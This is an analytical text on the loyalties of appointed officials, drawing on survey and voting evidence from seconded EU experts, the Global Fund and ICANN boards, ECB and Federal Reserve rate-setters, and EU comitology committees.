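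Seconded officials are the most useful test, because one body pays them while they work for another. A *seconded national expert* is usually a civil servant whose government lends them to the European Commission for a few years. The government keeps paying the salary, and most of these experts expect to return to their old jobs. If pay and career prospects decide loyalty, they should be loyal to their government. But they swear an oath of loyalty to the Commission and work there all day, so by the logic of primacy they should be loyal to the Commission.

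In 2004 Trondal sent questionnaires to 125 seconded experts and got 72 back. Only 5 percent felt a strong allegiance to their own government, against 69 percent for the Commission as a whole, 76 percent for their profession and 84 percent for the department where they worked. People may flatter themselves in surveys, but Trondal also asked about colleagues, and just 6 percent strongly agreed that seconded experts from other countries acted as government representatives.

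These figures need some caution. Of the 72 respondents, 37 came from Sweden, 20 from Norway and one from France. One interviewee said the French government used its seconded experts "to the maximum" and consulted them directly, but this sample can't show whether that was true. Most respondents already favoured European integration before they arrived, and 52 percent said their attitude had not changed since, so selection may explain a good part of the result. The Scandinavian bias probably explains less, since a broader survey had a similar result. LSE's *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence* (2015), which Trondal wrote with Zuzana Murdoch and Benny Geys, draws on a 2011 survey sent to all 1,098 seconded experts then at the Commission. The 400 who answered were also more attached to the Commission than one might expect. Both surveys measure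 how people felt, not what they argued for in meetings.

Trondal expected from the theory that senior experts would speak for the Commission as a whole, but higher-ranking respondents were more inclined to see seconded experts as government representatives. He suggests this is because senior people have more contact with national governments. If so, whom members talk to may matter as much as where they work, and a ministry could do a lot to keep its expert's loyalty by staying in touch.

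The theory also implies that loyalty to the body fades. Trondal warned in 2002 that "going native" in Brussels doesn't mean "staying native", because officials who go home return to their old papers and colleagues. He thought the effect would last longer in people who had attended intensively. A committee's purpose also seems to matter. In *The many faces of EU committee governance*, Egeberg, Schaefer and Trondal (2003) found that national loyalties weighed more in comitology committees than in the Commission's expert committees.

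### Seats that exist to carry an interest

The argument that some members should speak for a constituency is that a body's decisions burden different groups, and no neutral expert knows all of those burdens, while the people who bear them often do. The founders therefore give each group a seat, and if a member holds back to be impartial, nobody else on the body can make that group's case. Pressing the case is part of the mandate on such a body, so it doesn't count as serving the appointer in the sense used here, which requires departing from the mandate. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which includes both industry and civil society, rests at least partly on this idea.

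A representative can speak for a group without taking its orders, because the group can rely on having chosen the right person, as in Mansbridge's selection model. Trondal quotes a 2004 lecture in which Mansbridge said that "people do not do their best work when they are tightly controlled". In 1999 she had argued that people who share a group's experience are especially valuable as representatives when the group hasn't yet worked out what its interests are. Many people now affected by AI systems are probably in that position. For example, warehouse workers whose shifts are set by an algorithm may have plenty to tell a board but no agreed position for a representative to pass on.

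The argument has two weak points. First, open advocacy produces a fair result only if the seats cover a reasonably complete range of interests, and a lopsided one if a side is missing. Second, an organisation's interests can differ from those of the constituency it speaks for. A charity's nominee may defend the charity's grant rather than patients, which the argument doesn't justify.

### Two sets of written duties

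The Global Fund, a Geneva foundation that finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, designed its board around this argument. Under the bylaws of the Global Fund (2022), seven of the twenty voting members represent developing countries, eight represent donors, and five represent NGOs, affected communities, companies and private foundations. These members must act in the Fund's best interests, but "subject to their respective representative roles". Only the chair and vice-chair act in their personal capacities.

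The voting rule fits this design. If the board can't reach consensus, a motion needs the support of two-thirds of the donor side, which includes the company and foundation seats, and two-thirds of the side made up of developing countries, NGOs and communities. With everyone present, four members of either side can block it. This rule makes more sense for a board whose members represent interests than for a board of impartial judges.

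The people whom the seats represent see them the same way. GFAN (2025), a network of the Fund's advocates, asks readers of its guide to board meetings whether they know "who represents us". The guide also mentions a woman from Sidaction, a French AIDS charity, who sits with the French government's delegation. She presumably has obligations to the charity, the government and the Fund.

The Global Fund's *Code of Conduct for Governance Officials* (2021) puts the duties in the opposite order. A member's "primary duty of loyalty" is to the Fund, and the member reports to the constituency on how the Fund is doing. The Global Fund revised the code in 2020 partly to stress this duty further. But when the board amended the bylaws again in 2022, it kept the words "subject to". Bylaws would normally outrank a code of conduct, so on paper the constituency may still come first.

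The two texts are easier to reconcile if one separates the time before a decision from the time after it. Under the code, members are to convey their constituency's interests at meetings, even when those interests conflict with others, and then respect the board's decision even if it hurts the constituency. The Global Fund's *Policy on Conflict of Interest* (2020) accepts that a representative board has "inherent conflicts of interest". It also separates the interests members may argue for from private ones, which include a member's own earnings but not an interest the member shares with a broad class of people.

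By contrast, ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses, requires its directors to serve as individuals, "not as representatives" of the group that nominated them, an employer or any other constituency. Under its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), groups within the organisation nominate fifteen of the sixteen directors, but all directors must do what they reasonably believe is best for ICANN.

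Before joining ICANN's board, every director except the president signs a letter accepting that the Empowered Community, a body made up of ICANN's constituent groups, can remove them "at any time and for any reason". Particular groups nominate seven of the directors, and the process of removing one of these starts with a petition to the group that nominated them. The group must first invite the director to talk, and it can't accept a second petition in the same term if the first got as far as a public forum. ICANN also publishes how each director voted on policies that substantially affect the internet. So a nominating group may not instruct its director, but it can see how the director voted and then begin removal proceedings without alleging misconduct.

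ICANN still needs people to speak for its groups, but it gives that work to people other than its directors. The groups' representatives in the Empowered Community must act "solely as directed". Four liaisons attend board meetings without a vote and may use board papers to consult the committees that sent them. Trondal lists this kind of separation among the ways organisations cope with conflicting roles. The separation isn't complete, because ICANN's *At-Large Board Member Candidate Requirements*, the criteria for the director whom ordinary internet users' groups nominate, include a willingness to spend time engaging with that community on topics it cares about.

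### A union nominee and a confidential study

Suppose a national rail safety board has a seat for the union whose members operate level crossings by hand. The board's engineers show it a confidential study, which finds that automatic barriers would prevent several deaths a year and eliminate three hundred of the operators' jobs. The union's nominee believes the study. A pure delegate would warn the union and vote against the barriers, while a pure trustee would keep the study confidential and vote for them, unless the board's mandate covered employment.

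The theory of primary affiliation predicts how she is likely to react, but not what she should do. If she works for the union four days a week, she will probably think of the jobs first and look harder for faults in the study than she would if it threatened somebody else's members. If the union has lent her to the board full-time for three years, she will more likely think of the deaths first. A board that takes the theory seriously would ask what her main job is and give her enough time with the engineers to understand their reasoning, rather than rely on an independence clause to change how she sees the study.

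Under the representation argument, she has to make the case for the jobs, because nobody else will. She could ask whether the railway might install the barriers as operators retire, who would pay for retraining, and whether a cheaper change would save as many lives. But she must not cast doubt on a finding she believes, because her seat exists to give the board information it lacks.

She may not leak the study either. The board shows her such material only because she has agreed to keep it confidential. After a leak it would probably stop, and the union would be worse informed on every later decision. She can ask the chair to release the findings, or to let her consult the union's leaders under the same confidentiality terms. Asking them a hypothetical question instead is risky, because a sudden interest in automatic barriers would give the secret away.

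It is harder to say how she should vote. The Global Fund's bylaws, applied to her board, would let her vote against the barriers as the union's representative. Under the Fund's code she would put the board's purpose first, and under ICANN's rule she would vote for whatever she thought best for the board, knowing that the union could try to unseat her for it. If the written rules don't address this, the answer probably depends on who else has a vote. If drivers and passengers also have seats, her vote against the barriers represents one interest among several, but if they don't, it could help defeat a measure that protects people who have no representative on the board.

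Her position is more complicated if she operates a crossing herself. Her experience is a large part of why the union chose her, but her own wages would then depend on the vote. Under the Global Fund's policy, that would be a private interest unless three hundred operators count as a "broad class", which is arguable either way. The safest course would be to declare the interest, speak, and let the board decide whether she votes.

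### What would count against "both"

No vote could disprove the bare claim that members have mixed loyalties. If the nominee votes for the barriers, her loyalty to the board explains it, and if she votes against them, her loyalty to the union does.

Egeberg and Trondal also claim to know which loyalty should weigh more, and for whom. They would be wrong if officials who visit a committee a few times a year became as attached to it as officials who work alongside it every week. In Trondal's 2002 study, officials from the capitals had attended an average of six meetings of the Council's working groups in a year and those based in Brussels 82, and the Brussels group was more attached to the EU side, as predicted. It would also count against the theory if seconded experts consistently argued for the governments that paid them, or if returning officials kept the Commission's outlook for years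 after going home. And if each gain in loyalty to a committee came with an equal loss of loyalty to the ministry, Haas would be right that loyalties are transferred rather than added.

The theory leaves the word "primary" open to interpretation. Trondal's 2006 article treats the Commission as the seconded experts' primary affiliation. The 2015 article calls the same kind of official the "least likely case of autonomy" among Commission staff, because these officials keep their long-term tie to an employer at home. If the surveys had come out the other way, someone could have said that the ministry was the primary affiliation all along. To avoid this, researchers need to define the term before they look at the results, most simply by counting the hours spent working for each organization.

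A survey can't refute the claim that some members *ought* to represent a constituency, but the claim can be wrong about a particular body, as it plainly is about ICANN's directors. One can also check whether a member honours both duties. Over enough decisions in which the constituency's interest and the body's purpose conflict, a member who does should sometimes favour one and sometimes the other. A union nominee who opposed every rule that eliminated jobs, however many lives it saved, would be only a delegate, and one who never mentioned jobs would be neglecting half of the role. This check requires minutes that record who argued for what, which a body that meets in private may never publish.

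## Whether central bankers follow conditions at home

The ECB doesn't publish how individual members of its Governing Council vote on interest rates. The Council first openly admitted to a disagreement in September 2012, when the bank's president, Mario Draghi, told a press conference that there had been "one dissenting view" but didn't say whose it was (Hayo and Méon 2013, *Behind closed doors*). The evidence therefore comes from the interest rates the Council sets and the speeches its members give.

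The European Central Bank's national governors, appointed at home, and its six Executive Board members, appointed jointly by the euro countries' leaders, set one interest rate for economies that often need different ones. If Ireland is booming while Italy stagnates, a higher rate would suit Ireland and a lower one Italy. An Irish governor who serves the mandate should give the Irish boom only its small weight in the euro-area average, because the mandate covers the whole euro area.

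A governor who gives a boom at home more weight than the mandate calls for has a home bias, but isn't necessarily serving the government at home. Governments usually like to borrow cheaply, so an Irish governor who wants higher rates because of Irish inflation may well annoy the Irish finance minister. Evidence that members follow conditions at home is therefore weaker support for the delegate view than it seems.

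### Two countries and one interest rate

Economists often describe a central bank's decisions with a *Taylor rule*, named after John Taylor, who proposed the original version in 1993. Under such a rule, the bank raises its interest rate when inflation is above target and when the economy is producing more than its long-run trend:

target rate = r + p + b × (inflation − p) + c × (output gap)

Here r is the normal interest rate after inflation, p is the inflation target, and the output gap is the distance between actual output and its trend. The numbers b and c measure how strongly the bank reacts to each. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the bank ignores output, that r is 1 and p is 2, and that b is 1.5. The rule is then:

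target rate = 3 + 1.5 × (inflation − 2)

If inflation is on target at 2 percent, the bank sets a rate of 3 percent. Each extra point of inflation adds 1.5 points to the rate. If the rate rose by less than inflation, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms just when the bank wanted to discourage it.

Now imagine a euro area with only two countries.

| | Country A | Country B | Euro area |
|---|---|---|---|
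| Share of GDP | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Inflation | 1% | 4% | 2.2% |
| Rate under the rule | 1.5% | 6.0% | 3.3% |

If the two governors are delegates, A's wants 1.5 percent and B's wants 6.0. If each has bargaining influence in proportion to the size of their country's economy, they settle on 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 6.0, which is 3.3 percent. If they are trustees, they apply the rule to average inflation of 2.2 percent and also choose 3.3 percent. The results match because both countries use the same rule and the rule is a straight line, so averaging the two inflation rates and then applying the rule gives the same answer as averaging the two preferred interest rates.

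An outsider who sees only the 3.3 percent therefore can't tell whether delegates or trustees chose it. If each country had the same influence, delegates would settle on 3.75 percent, while trustees would still choose 3.3. So one sign that governors are acting as delegates would be a rate that suits small countries better than their share of the economy would justify.

Researchers disagree about whether this sign appears. According to Hayo and Méon, Sturm and Wollmershäuser (2008) found that small countries had more than proportional weight in the ECB's decisions, while von Hagen and Brückner (2003) and Kool (2006), using data from the euro's early years, found that large countries, particularly France and Germany, had too much.

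### Fourteen versions of the Governing Council

Hayo and Méon tried to infer from the ECB's interest rates what its members were aiming for. They used Taylor rules for each country, most of them estimated on pre-euro data, to calculate the rate each country would have chosen for itself between January 1999 and December 2006. They then combined these rates into 14 scenarios, which varied in how the members decided and in whether they wanted the best rate for their home country or for the euro area. In some scenarios the median member decided, in others the president decided alone, and in others the members bargained, which meant averaging the rates they wanted. Hayo and Méon compared the scenarios with Eonia, the average rate banks charged one another for overnight loans.

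| Scenario | R² | Typical error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| All members pursue euro-area goals | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| All pursue national goals and bargain, weighted by GDP | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| All pursue national goals and bargain with equal weights | 0.82 | 1.34 |
| Governors pursue national goals, Board pursues euro-area goals, equal weights | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| President alone sets the rate that suits his home country | 0.79 | 2.36 |

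R² is the share of the variation in the actual rate that a scenario accounts for. The root mean square error (RMSE) is roughly how far the scenario's rate was from the actual one, in percentage points. Hayo and Méon ranked the scenarios on eight such criteria, and the one with national goals and GDP weights came first overall. They concluded, contrary to the ECB's official position, that the Council's decisions seem to result from bargaining among members who pursue national objectives.

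The winning scenario fits less well than its ranking suggests. Every scenario predicted rates that were too high on average. The winning one averaged 3.77 percent, while the actual rate averaged 2.98. The actual rate had a standard deviation of 0.91, so guessing 2.98 percent every month would have produced about the same typical error as the winning scenario. R² doesn't penalise a rate that is consistently too high, so the scenario in which the president decides alone does well on R² despite missing by more than two points. Still, the winning scenario follows the movements of the actual rate much better than the one with euro-area goals.

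In the two-country example, these two scenarios would give exactly the same rate. They differ so much in the real data probably mainly because Hayo and Méon used different rules for them. For national goals, they used each country's own Taylor rule. For euro-area goals, they used a single rule that Hayo and Hofmann had estimated for the euro area in 2006.

Suppose that country B's central bank has traditionally reacted more strongly to inflation, so its rule multiplies the gap by 2 instead of 1.5. B's governor now wants 7.0 percent, and GDP-weighted bargaining gives 3.7. A researcher who applies the rule with the 1.5 multiplier to average inflation still gets 3.3 for the trustees. If the Council sets 3.7, the decision seems to fit delegates better, although trustees who respected both countries' traditions and averaged the two preferred rates by GDP would also have chosen 3.7.

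Hayo and Méon considered such a benchmark in a footnote. They accepted that full devotion to the euro area could mean weighting the national rates by GDP, but set this alternative aside because it would mix how the Council decides with how it should decide. The omission is unfortunate, because GDP weighting is the most natural description of a trustee and is nearly identical to their winning scenario. That scenario differs only in counting a country's GDP twice if one of its nationals sits on the Executive Board. If only country A had a Board member, its weight would rise from 60 to 75 percent, and the rate in the original example would fall from 3.3 to about 2.6. In practice, the difference may have been small, since Hayo and Méon tentatively suggest that conditions in the Board members' home countries resembled those in the euro area as a whole.

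So the gap between 0.25 and 0.78 is weak evidence about members' goals, and may mostly reflect the choice of Taylor rules. One of the paper's checks supports this. With Taylor's original rule for every country, the scenario in which all members follow national conditions no longer fitted best. The best one had national governors bargaining with a Board that cared about the euro area, although the scenarios as a group fitted worse than before. Egeberg and Trondal's theory of primary affiliation would predict this split, since the governors work at home and the Board works in Frankfurt. With a different set of estimated rules, however, the all-national scenario fitted best again.

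They also tried a council whose members had two loyalties, each wanting the simple average of the national rate and the euro-area rate. This council didn't beat the all-national scenario. With GDP weights, it had an R² of 0.59 and a typical error of 1.04. But half of each member's preference came from the same separately estimated euro-area rule, so the test has the same flaw.

Even a model that fit the rate perfectly wouldn't show how members reached it. Hayo and Méon acknowledge that their models can't separate hard bargaining from deliberation. Governors might report on their home economies because colleagues need the information, and the Council might then combine the reports to assess the euro area as a whole. This would be a sensible way for trustees to use their national knowledge, and it would produce the same average as bargaining.

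### What members say in public

Speeches are useful because each can be attributed to one person. In the two-country example, the trustees and the delegates choose the same rate, but B's delegate would argue for 6 percent and B's trustee for 3.3 percent. *The (Home) Bias of European Central Bankers* (Bennani and Neuenkirch, 2015) uses 1,618 speeches, given between January 1999 and April 2014 by Executive Board members and the heads of the 11 largest national central banks, to measure how *hawkish* (in favour of higher rates) or *dovish* (in favour of lower ones) each speech was.

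They did this by counting hawkish words, such as "high", "strong" and "increase", and dovish words, such as "low", "weak" and "decrease". The tone of a speech was the number of hawkish words minus the number of dovish ones, divided by the total of both, which gave a score from −1 to 1. A speech with thirty hawkish words and ten dovish ones scored 0.5. They dropped speeches with fewer than ten such words, which left 1,202. As a check, they compared each year's average tone with the ECB's main interest rate and found a correlation of 0.82.

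They then related the tone to forecasts of growth and inflation over the next twelve months, both for the euro area and for the speaker's own country. An extra point of expected growth in the euro area made a speech 0.047 more hawkish, and an extra point at home, relative to the euro area, made it 0.043 more hawkish. Expected inflation in the euro area also mattered, but expected inflation at home had no detectable effect. Bennani and Neuenkirch concluded that members give equal weight to growth at home and growth in the euro area.

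Their figures imply a stronger home bias on growth than that. The national variable in their equation is the gap between the home forecast and the euro-area one. If forecasters expect an extra point of growth in the euro area but none in the speaker's country, the euro-area term adds 0.047 to the tone. But the speaker's country has fallen a point further behind the average, which subtracts 0.043, so the tone barely changes. If forecasters expect the extra point only in the speaker's country, the tone rises by 0.043. So when members talked about the economy, growth in their own country seems to have affected their tone far more than growth elsewhere.

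The pattern for inflation is different, and the mandate may explain why. The treaty puts price stability first and the ECB has to judge it for the euro area as a whole, so a governor who publicly worried about prices in one country would clearly be going against the text. Supporting growth is a secondary objective with looser wording, which gives members more room to consider their own economies. If this is right, a precise mandate limits home bias more than a vague one, which isn't encouraging for bodies whose founding texts ask for balanced advice on a broad subject.

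But the effect is small. Speeches typically differed in tone by about 0.31, so an extra point of growth at home moved a speech by roughly a seventh of the usual difference. The effect may also have less to do with interest rates than it seems. A Spanish governor who reports that the Spanish economy is "strong" and "improving" gets a hawkish score, even if the governor thinks rates are fine where they are. Other phrases are scored in the wrong direction. "Low unemployment", for example, counts as dovish, although it is usually a reason to raise rates.

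Bennani and Neuenkirch also compared the 677 speeches that members gave in their own countries with the 525 they gave elsewhere. Growth in a member's own country had an estimated effect of 0.040 in the speeches at home, which was statistically significant, and 0.030 in the speeches abroad, which was not. They concluded that members adjust what they say to their audience. If they are right, a member who stressed national conditions only to a national audience might be doing so for show, and might be an ordinary trustee in the meeting room.

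However, one significant estimate and one insignificant estimate don't establish that the two differ. Their standard errors, which measure uncertainty, are 0.019 at home and 0.026 abroad. If we treat the two groups of speeches as independent, the standard error of the gap between the estimates is the square root of 0.019² + 0.026², or about 0.032. The gap is 0.010, less than a third of that. Members may well speak differently at home, but these figures are quite compatible with no difference.

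Bennani and Neuenkirch think speeches are a good guide to votes, because public disagreement can unsettle financial markets and a member of such a consensus-minded body wouldn't risk that lightly. They also cite research in which members' informal statements helped to predict the next rate decision. Against this, they report a finding from the US Federal Reserve, where the heads of regional banks take turns to vote. Hayo and Neuenkirch (2013) found that regional conditions mattered particularly in the speeches of those who had no vote at the time, when speaking up for one's region is easier because it has no direct effect on the outcome.

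Some differences between speakers had nothing to do with current conditions. Even with the forecasts held constant, Finnish, Irish and Italian members sounded more dovish than German ones. Among the national governors, those whose central banks had been least independent of government in 1993 tended to be the most dovish, with a correlation of 0.75 on one measure of independence. Bennani and Neuenkirch suggest that the national banks kept their old habits after the euro's founding treaty made them all formally independent. Pressure from current governments is hard to see as the cause. A governor who has spent twenty years in an institution will have absorbed its view of inflation, and may bring that view to Frankfurt without thinking of it as national.

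### When the government at home is in debt

A government may or may not want the interest rate that suits its country's growth and inflation. Government debt is a more direct test of the delegate view than either of these, because a highly indebted government nearly always gains from lower rates. When a central bank puts the government's need for cheap borrowing ahead of stable prices, economists call it *fiscal dominance*.

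Bennani and Neuenkirch found a hint that central bankers followed conditions at home after September 2008, when the financial crisis reached its peak. For each percentage point by which a government's borrowing rate exceeded Germany's, speeches by that country's central banker were 0.021 more dovish. There was no such link before the crisis. Once they included this difference in borrowing rates, growth and inflation at home no longer had a clear effect.

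Heinemann and Kemper (2026), in *ECB Council Members' Objectives and Public Debt at Home*, examined the question much more thoroughly, using language models rather than a word count to analyze 4,680 speeches from 1997 to mid-2024. GPT-4o mini scored how much attention each speech gave to price stability and five other objectives, including climate protection, the distribution of income and wealth, and the government bond market. GPT-5 mini scored the speaker's position on each objective, with price stability rated from −1 (very dovish) to 1 (very hawkish).

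Heinemann and Kemper studied the link with debt in the 2,196 speeches by national governors. Countries such as Greece and Germany differ in many ways besides debt, so simply comparing their governors would prove little. The study therefore included *country effects*, which compare each country only with itself at other times, and *year effects*, which remove whatever affected all the countries in a given year, such as the 2022 surge in inflation.

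After these adjustments, governors still talked less about price stability and became more dovish when debt at home rose. When a country's debt rose by ten points, say from 60 to 70 percent of GDP, its governor's attention to price stability fell by about 0.07 on a five-point scale, and the governor's position became about 0.05 more dovish. These shifts are modest for such a large increase in debt, but debt has risen by much more than that in several euro countries. There was also some evidence that the effect was larger where debt was already high.

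A government with more debt might appoint a more dovish governor, or a sitting governor might change position. To separate the two, Heinemann and Kemper replaced the country effects with governor effects, which compare each governor only with himself or herself at other times. Most of the link between debt and attention to price stability then disappeared, and the ten-point rise in debt went with a fall of only 0.01, which was not significant. The drop in attention to prices therefore appears to have come mainly from new governors taking over.

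The link between debt and dovishness stayed at about 0.05. This suggests that individual governors changed their positions, which selection at the time of appointment can't explain. But the estimate is much less certain than before. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that if there were no link, chance alone would produce one this strong up to one time in ten.

The language models' scores also deserve some caution. Heinemann and Kemper checked the attention scores against a list of words for each objective, and most of the results pointed the same way but were too imprecise to confirm the link. A list of words can't recognise what a speaker thinks of an objective, so they checked the position scores against 600 short passages labelled by human assistants. On price stability, the model came within 0.5 of the human score 68 percent of the time, but that is a loose test on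 a scale only two points long. The finding that held when each governor was compared with himself or herself therefore depends on the less reliable of the two measures.

Heinemann and Kemper have only circumstantial evidence, by their own account, that debt causes governors to change their views, since other things that change within a country over time could affect both debt and speeches. The most obvious is a recession. If Spain has a slump that the rest of the euro area avoids, Spanish debt rises as a share of GDP, and a Spanish governor has a reason to want lower rates whatever the finance ministry wants.

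One of their robustness checks used the government's annual budget balance instead of its debt, and governors were again more dovish when public finances were worse. When they adjusted the balance for the business cycle, the estimate fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. So at least part of the link may be a response to national recessions, which would still be a home bias but not obviously a favour to the government.

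Even governors who respond to debt at home may be serving the mandate. The ECB regards an unwarranted rise in one country's borrowing costs as a threat to its policy, because changes in its interest rate may then not reach that country's economy properly. In 2022 it created an instrument for buying such a country's bonds under certain conditions. A governor from an indebted country who talks about bond markets may be drawing attention to a problem the mandate requires the Council to solve, and may notice it sooner than colleagues whose governments can borrow easily.

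Heinemann and Kemper report that Giesenow and de Haan (2019) rejected the hypothesis that a national government's ideology affects the monetary policy decisions of its independent central bank. This is a further reason to doubt that governments direct their central bankers. If ministers gave instructions, or governors tried to please them, policy should shift when a left-wing government replaces a right-wing one.

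This result is compatible with the findings on debt. Left-wing and right-wing ministers presumably both prefer to pay less interest on a debt of 130 percent of GDP, so a governor could be responsive to the treasury without appearing partisan. But the result counts against the cruder version of the delegate view, in which members side with whoever won the last election. The evidence fits better with influences that outlast a government, such as a country's debt or its traditions.

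### Published votes at the Federal Reserve

The US Federal Reserve publishes how each official votes on interest rates, so researchers don't have to guess from speeches. Of the twelve voters, seven are governors in Washington, whom the US president nominates and the Senate confirms, and five are presidents of regional Reserve Banks.

According to Hayo and Méon, Gildea (1992) found that unemployment in a regional president's part of the country helped predict how that president voted. *Regional Influences on FOMC Voting Patterns* (Meade and Sheets, 2005) reached similar conclusions and found that home-region conditions also influenced the Washington governors, who are supposed to represent only the national interest.

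The result for the governors is more revealing than the one for the regional presidents. A regional president has an employer in the region and might lean towards it to keep the job. The governors owe their seats to the US president and the Senate, and nobody in their home region can instruct or remove them. If they lean towards that region anyway, the likely causes are what they know, whom they talk to and what they have lived through. The hope of a job back home might play some part, but it seems unlikely to explain a general pattern. By the same reasoning, the ECB's governors could lean towards their home countries without any pressure from their governments, and the European studies can't rule this out.

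In Stephen Miran's case, the relevant home was the White House, where he chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers. Donald Trump chose him in August 2025 to fill a vacant seat on the Federal Reserve's board, with only a few months left in its term. Miran took office on 16 September, taking leave from his White House job instead of resigning. He could therefore expect to return to working for Trump, who had appointed him and was publicly demanding lower interest rates.

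Miran attended six rate-setting meetings and dissented at all of them, according to Quartz (2026). At the three meetings in 2025, the committee cut rates by a quarter of a point and he wanted a larger cut. At the first three in 2026, it left rates alone and he wanted a quarter-point cut. All six of his dissents were in the direction Trump favoured. At the April meeting, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), nobody else voted for a cut. Three regional presidents dissented in the opposite direction, agreeing with leaving rates alone but objecting to wording that hinted at future cuts. The committee had not been so divided for 34 years, according to Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026).

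Miran may have been the perfect delegate, but his resignation from his White House job offers a rough test of whether it was influencing him. He left it in February 2026, as he had promised the Senate he would, according to Fox Business' *Trump-appointed Fed Governor Stephen Miran resigns from White House post*. If he had been voting for cuts so that he would be welcome back there, he no longer had the same reason to, yet he dissented in the same direction at the next two meetings.

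That favours selection over pressure, but not decisively. Miran's term on the board had expired at the end of January, and he was staying on until the president found a successor. He still needed Trump's favour if he wanted another term or a post in the administration. He also had some tie to the president who chose him throughout his time on the board.

Miran explained his position in terms of the mandate. In his resignation letter to Trump, Miran (2026) wrote that he had argued for the Federal Reserve to do better at "accounting for nonmonetary forces", meaning influences on the economy other than its own policy. An economist can hold that view sincerely, and a president who wants lower rates has reason to appoint one who does. Trump got a reliable vote for lower rates, but if he chose Miran because Miran already held this view, he didn't need to influence Miran's votes, and Miran didn't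 serve his appointer in the sense used here.

Miran left the board in May 2026 to make room for Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to chair the Federal Reserve. The delegate view predicts that a new member will take much the same positions as a predecessor chosen by the same appointer. Four months after Miran left, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Warsh defended the increase, saying it would help bring inflation back to the 2 percent goal. *Trump rips 'hostile' Fed board after interest rate hike but defends Warsh* (Carter, 2026) reported that the president attacked the board but spared Warsh.

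The same president filled the same seat twice, first with someone who always wanted lower rates and then with someone who defended raising them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two men faced different economic data, and a new chair has good reasons to stand by the committee's decision whatever he argued for beforehand. Miran also had less job security, since he held an expired seat, while a full term on the board lasts fourteen years. That protection may be weaker than it was, because the White House threatened in August 2026 to fire another governor, Lisa Cook, as Rowe (2026) reported in *White House sends letter to Lisa Cook threatening to fire her*.

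Warsh also has less to gain from pleasing Trump than Miran did. A chair serves for four years, so the decision on a second term for Warsh will come in 2030, after Trump has left office.

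## National officials on EU committees

Unlike the governors on the ECB's Governing Council, national officials on comitology committees may take instructions from their governments, so one would expect them to follow their governments much more closely. Surveys and voting records suggest that many do when their government has a clear preference, but that on most items their governments have only weak preferences.

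### From draft to decision

Brandsma and Blom-Hansen (2008), in *The EU Comitology System*, counted about 200 committees on subjects ranging from high-speed rail to nitrate pollution from farms. The AI Act also has such a committee for its implementing rules.

Suppose an EU law lets meat processors clean carcasses only with substances the Commission has approved. The Commission drafts an approval and sends it to the committee for that law, where every member state has a seat. A Commission official chairs the meeting and sets the agenda but has no vote. The national officials discuss the draft, and the Commission can change it during or after the meeting to win over doubters.

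The next step depends on the procedure the law prescribes. Under the *advisory procedure*, the committee decides by simple majority and the Commission only has to take note of the result. Under the stricter *examination procedure*, the committee needs a *qualified majority*, which today means at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Rejecting a draft also takes a qualified majority, so the committee can approve the draft, reject it, or do neither.

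| Committee's vote | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Qualified majority in favour | Adopt the draft |
| Qualified majority against | Amend the draft or appeal, but not adopt it |
| Neither ("no opinion") | Usually adopt the draft, but in sensitive cases only amend it or appeal |

A committee can end up with "no opinion" even if nobody votes against the draft, because abstentions don't count in favour. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population, so if they and any fourth country abstain, the draft can't get the support of countries with 65 percent of the population, which it needs to pass.

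The sensitive cases include drafts on taxation, financial services and the health or safety of people, animals and plants, as well as any draft that a simple majority of member states opposes. The Commission can take these to an Appeal Committee, where governments usually send diplomats from their permanent representations in Brussels. If the Appeal Committee can't reach a qualified majority for or against the draft, the Commission may still adopt it. A government that wants a product on the market but doesn't want to tell its voters can therefore abstain in both committees and let the Commission take the blame.

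National officials also sit on two other kinds of EU committee. Expert groups advise the Commission, usually before it has a firm proposal, and don't vote. Council working parties negotiate proposed laws before ambassadors and ministers consider them. They don't formally vote either, but their members know that the ministers can.

### What officials said about their roles

Between 1997 and 1999, researchers gave a questionnaire to national officials attending seminars on EU committees, mostly in Maastricht. Egeberg and colleagues based their comparison of the three kinds of committee on 218 replies from 14 countries. Trondal, in *EU Committee Governance and the Emerging Community Administration*, gives a fuller breakdown of the same replies, including these figures:

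| | Expert groups | Council working parties | Comitology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues from other countries are mainly government representatives | 45% | 77% | 74% |
| Colleagues from other countries are mainly independent experts | 33% | 11% | 6% |
| I usually have clear instructions | 28% | 35% | 46% |
| I usually take the position that is best for my country | 63% | 72% | 66% |
| I usually take the position that my expertise suggests | 43% | 43% | 34% |

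Comitology committees look much more like Council working parties than like expert groups. This fits poorly with Joerges and Neyer's account of deliberation, which they based on a comitology committee. But the difference between comitology committees and expert groups is much clearer in what officials said about their colleagues than about themselves. In expert groups, 63 percent of officials said they usually took the position best for their country, almost the same share as in comitology. People may judge colleagues partly by the setting, so that anyone who votes for a country looks like its representative.

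About three-quarters of comitology members saw their colleagues as government representatives, yet fewer than half usually had clear instructions. Many officials therefore seem to represent their governments without anyone telling them what to say. An official who spends most of the week in a ministry can usually guess what it wants and may well agree, so selection or a shared outlook explains this behaviour better than pressure does.

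Firms and interest groups at home also influenced committee members. In comitology, 44 percent of members gave much consideration to the arguments of firms and interest groups they knew in their own country, compared with 26 percent in expert groups. Only 13 percent gave as much consideration to such groups at the European level. Büthe and Mattli's finding that national industries drive much of the politics of standards may therefore apply to these committees too.

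Trondal accepts that the sample isn't representative. It included 60 Spaniards and 34 Swedes but only four French officials, and no Italians. The three groups also overlap, because 61 people sat on at least two kinds of committee. Expert groups drew more of their members from specialist ministries and agencies, so part of the difference may come from whom governments send rather than from what happens in meetings. It would have helped to compare the same person's answers about two kinds of committee, but Trondal's tables compare only the groups.

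Norway isn't a member of the EU, but it sends officials to the Commission's expert groups. In a survey from about the same time, roughly half of the Norwegian respondents saw their colleagues mainly as independent experts, and about two-thirds seldom or never had instructions. One admitted to sometimes representing the committee's views back in Norway. These results fit the picture of expert groups as looser bodies, but only about 25 Norwegians answered, so each person accounts for about four percentage points. Norway also has no vote in the Council, which may make it easier for its officials to think of themselves as experts.

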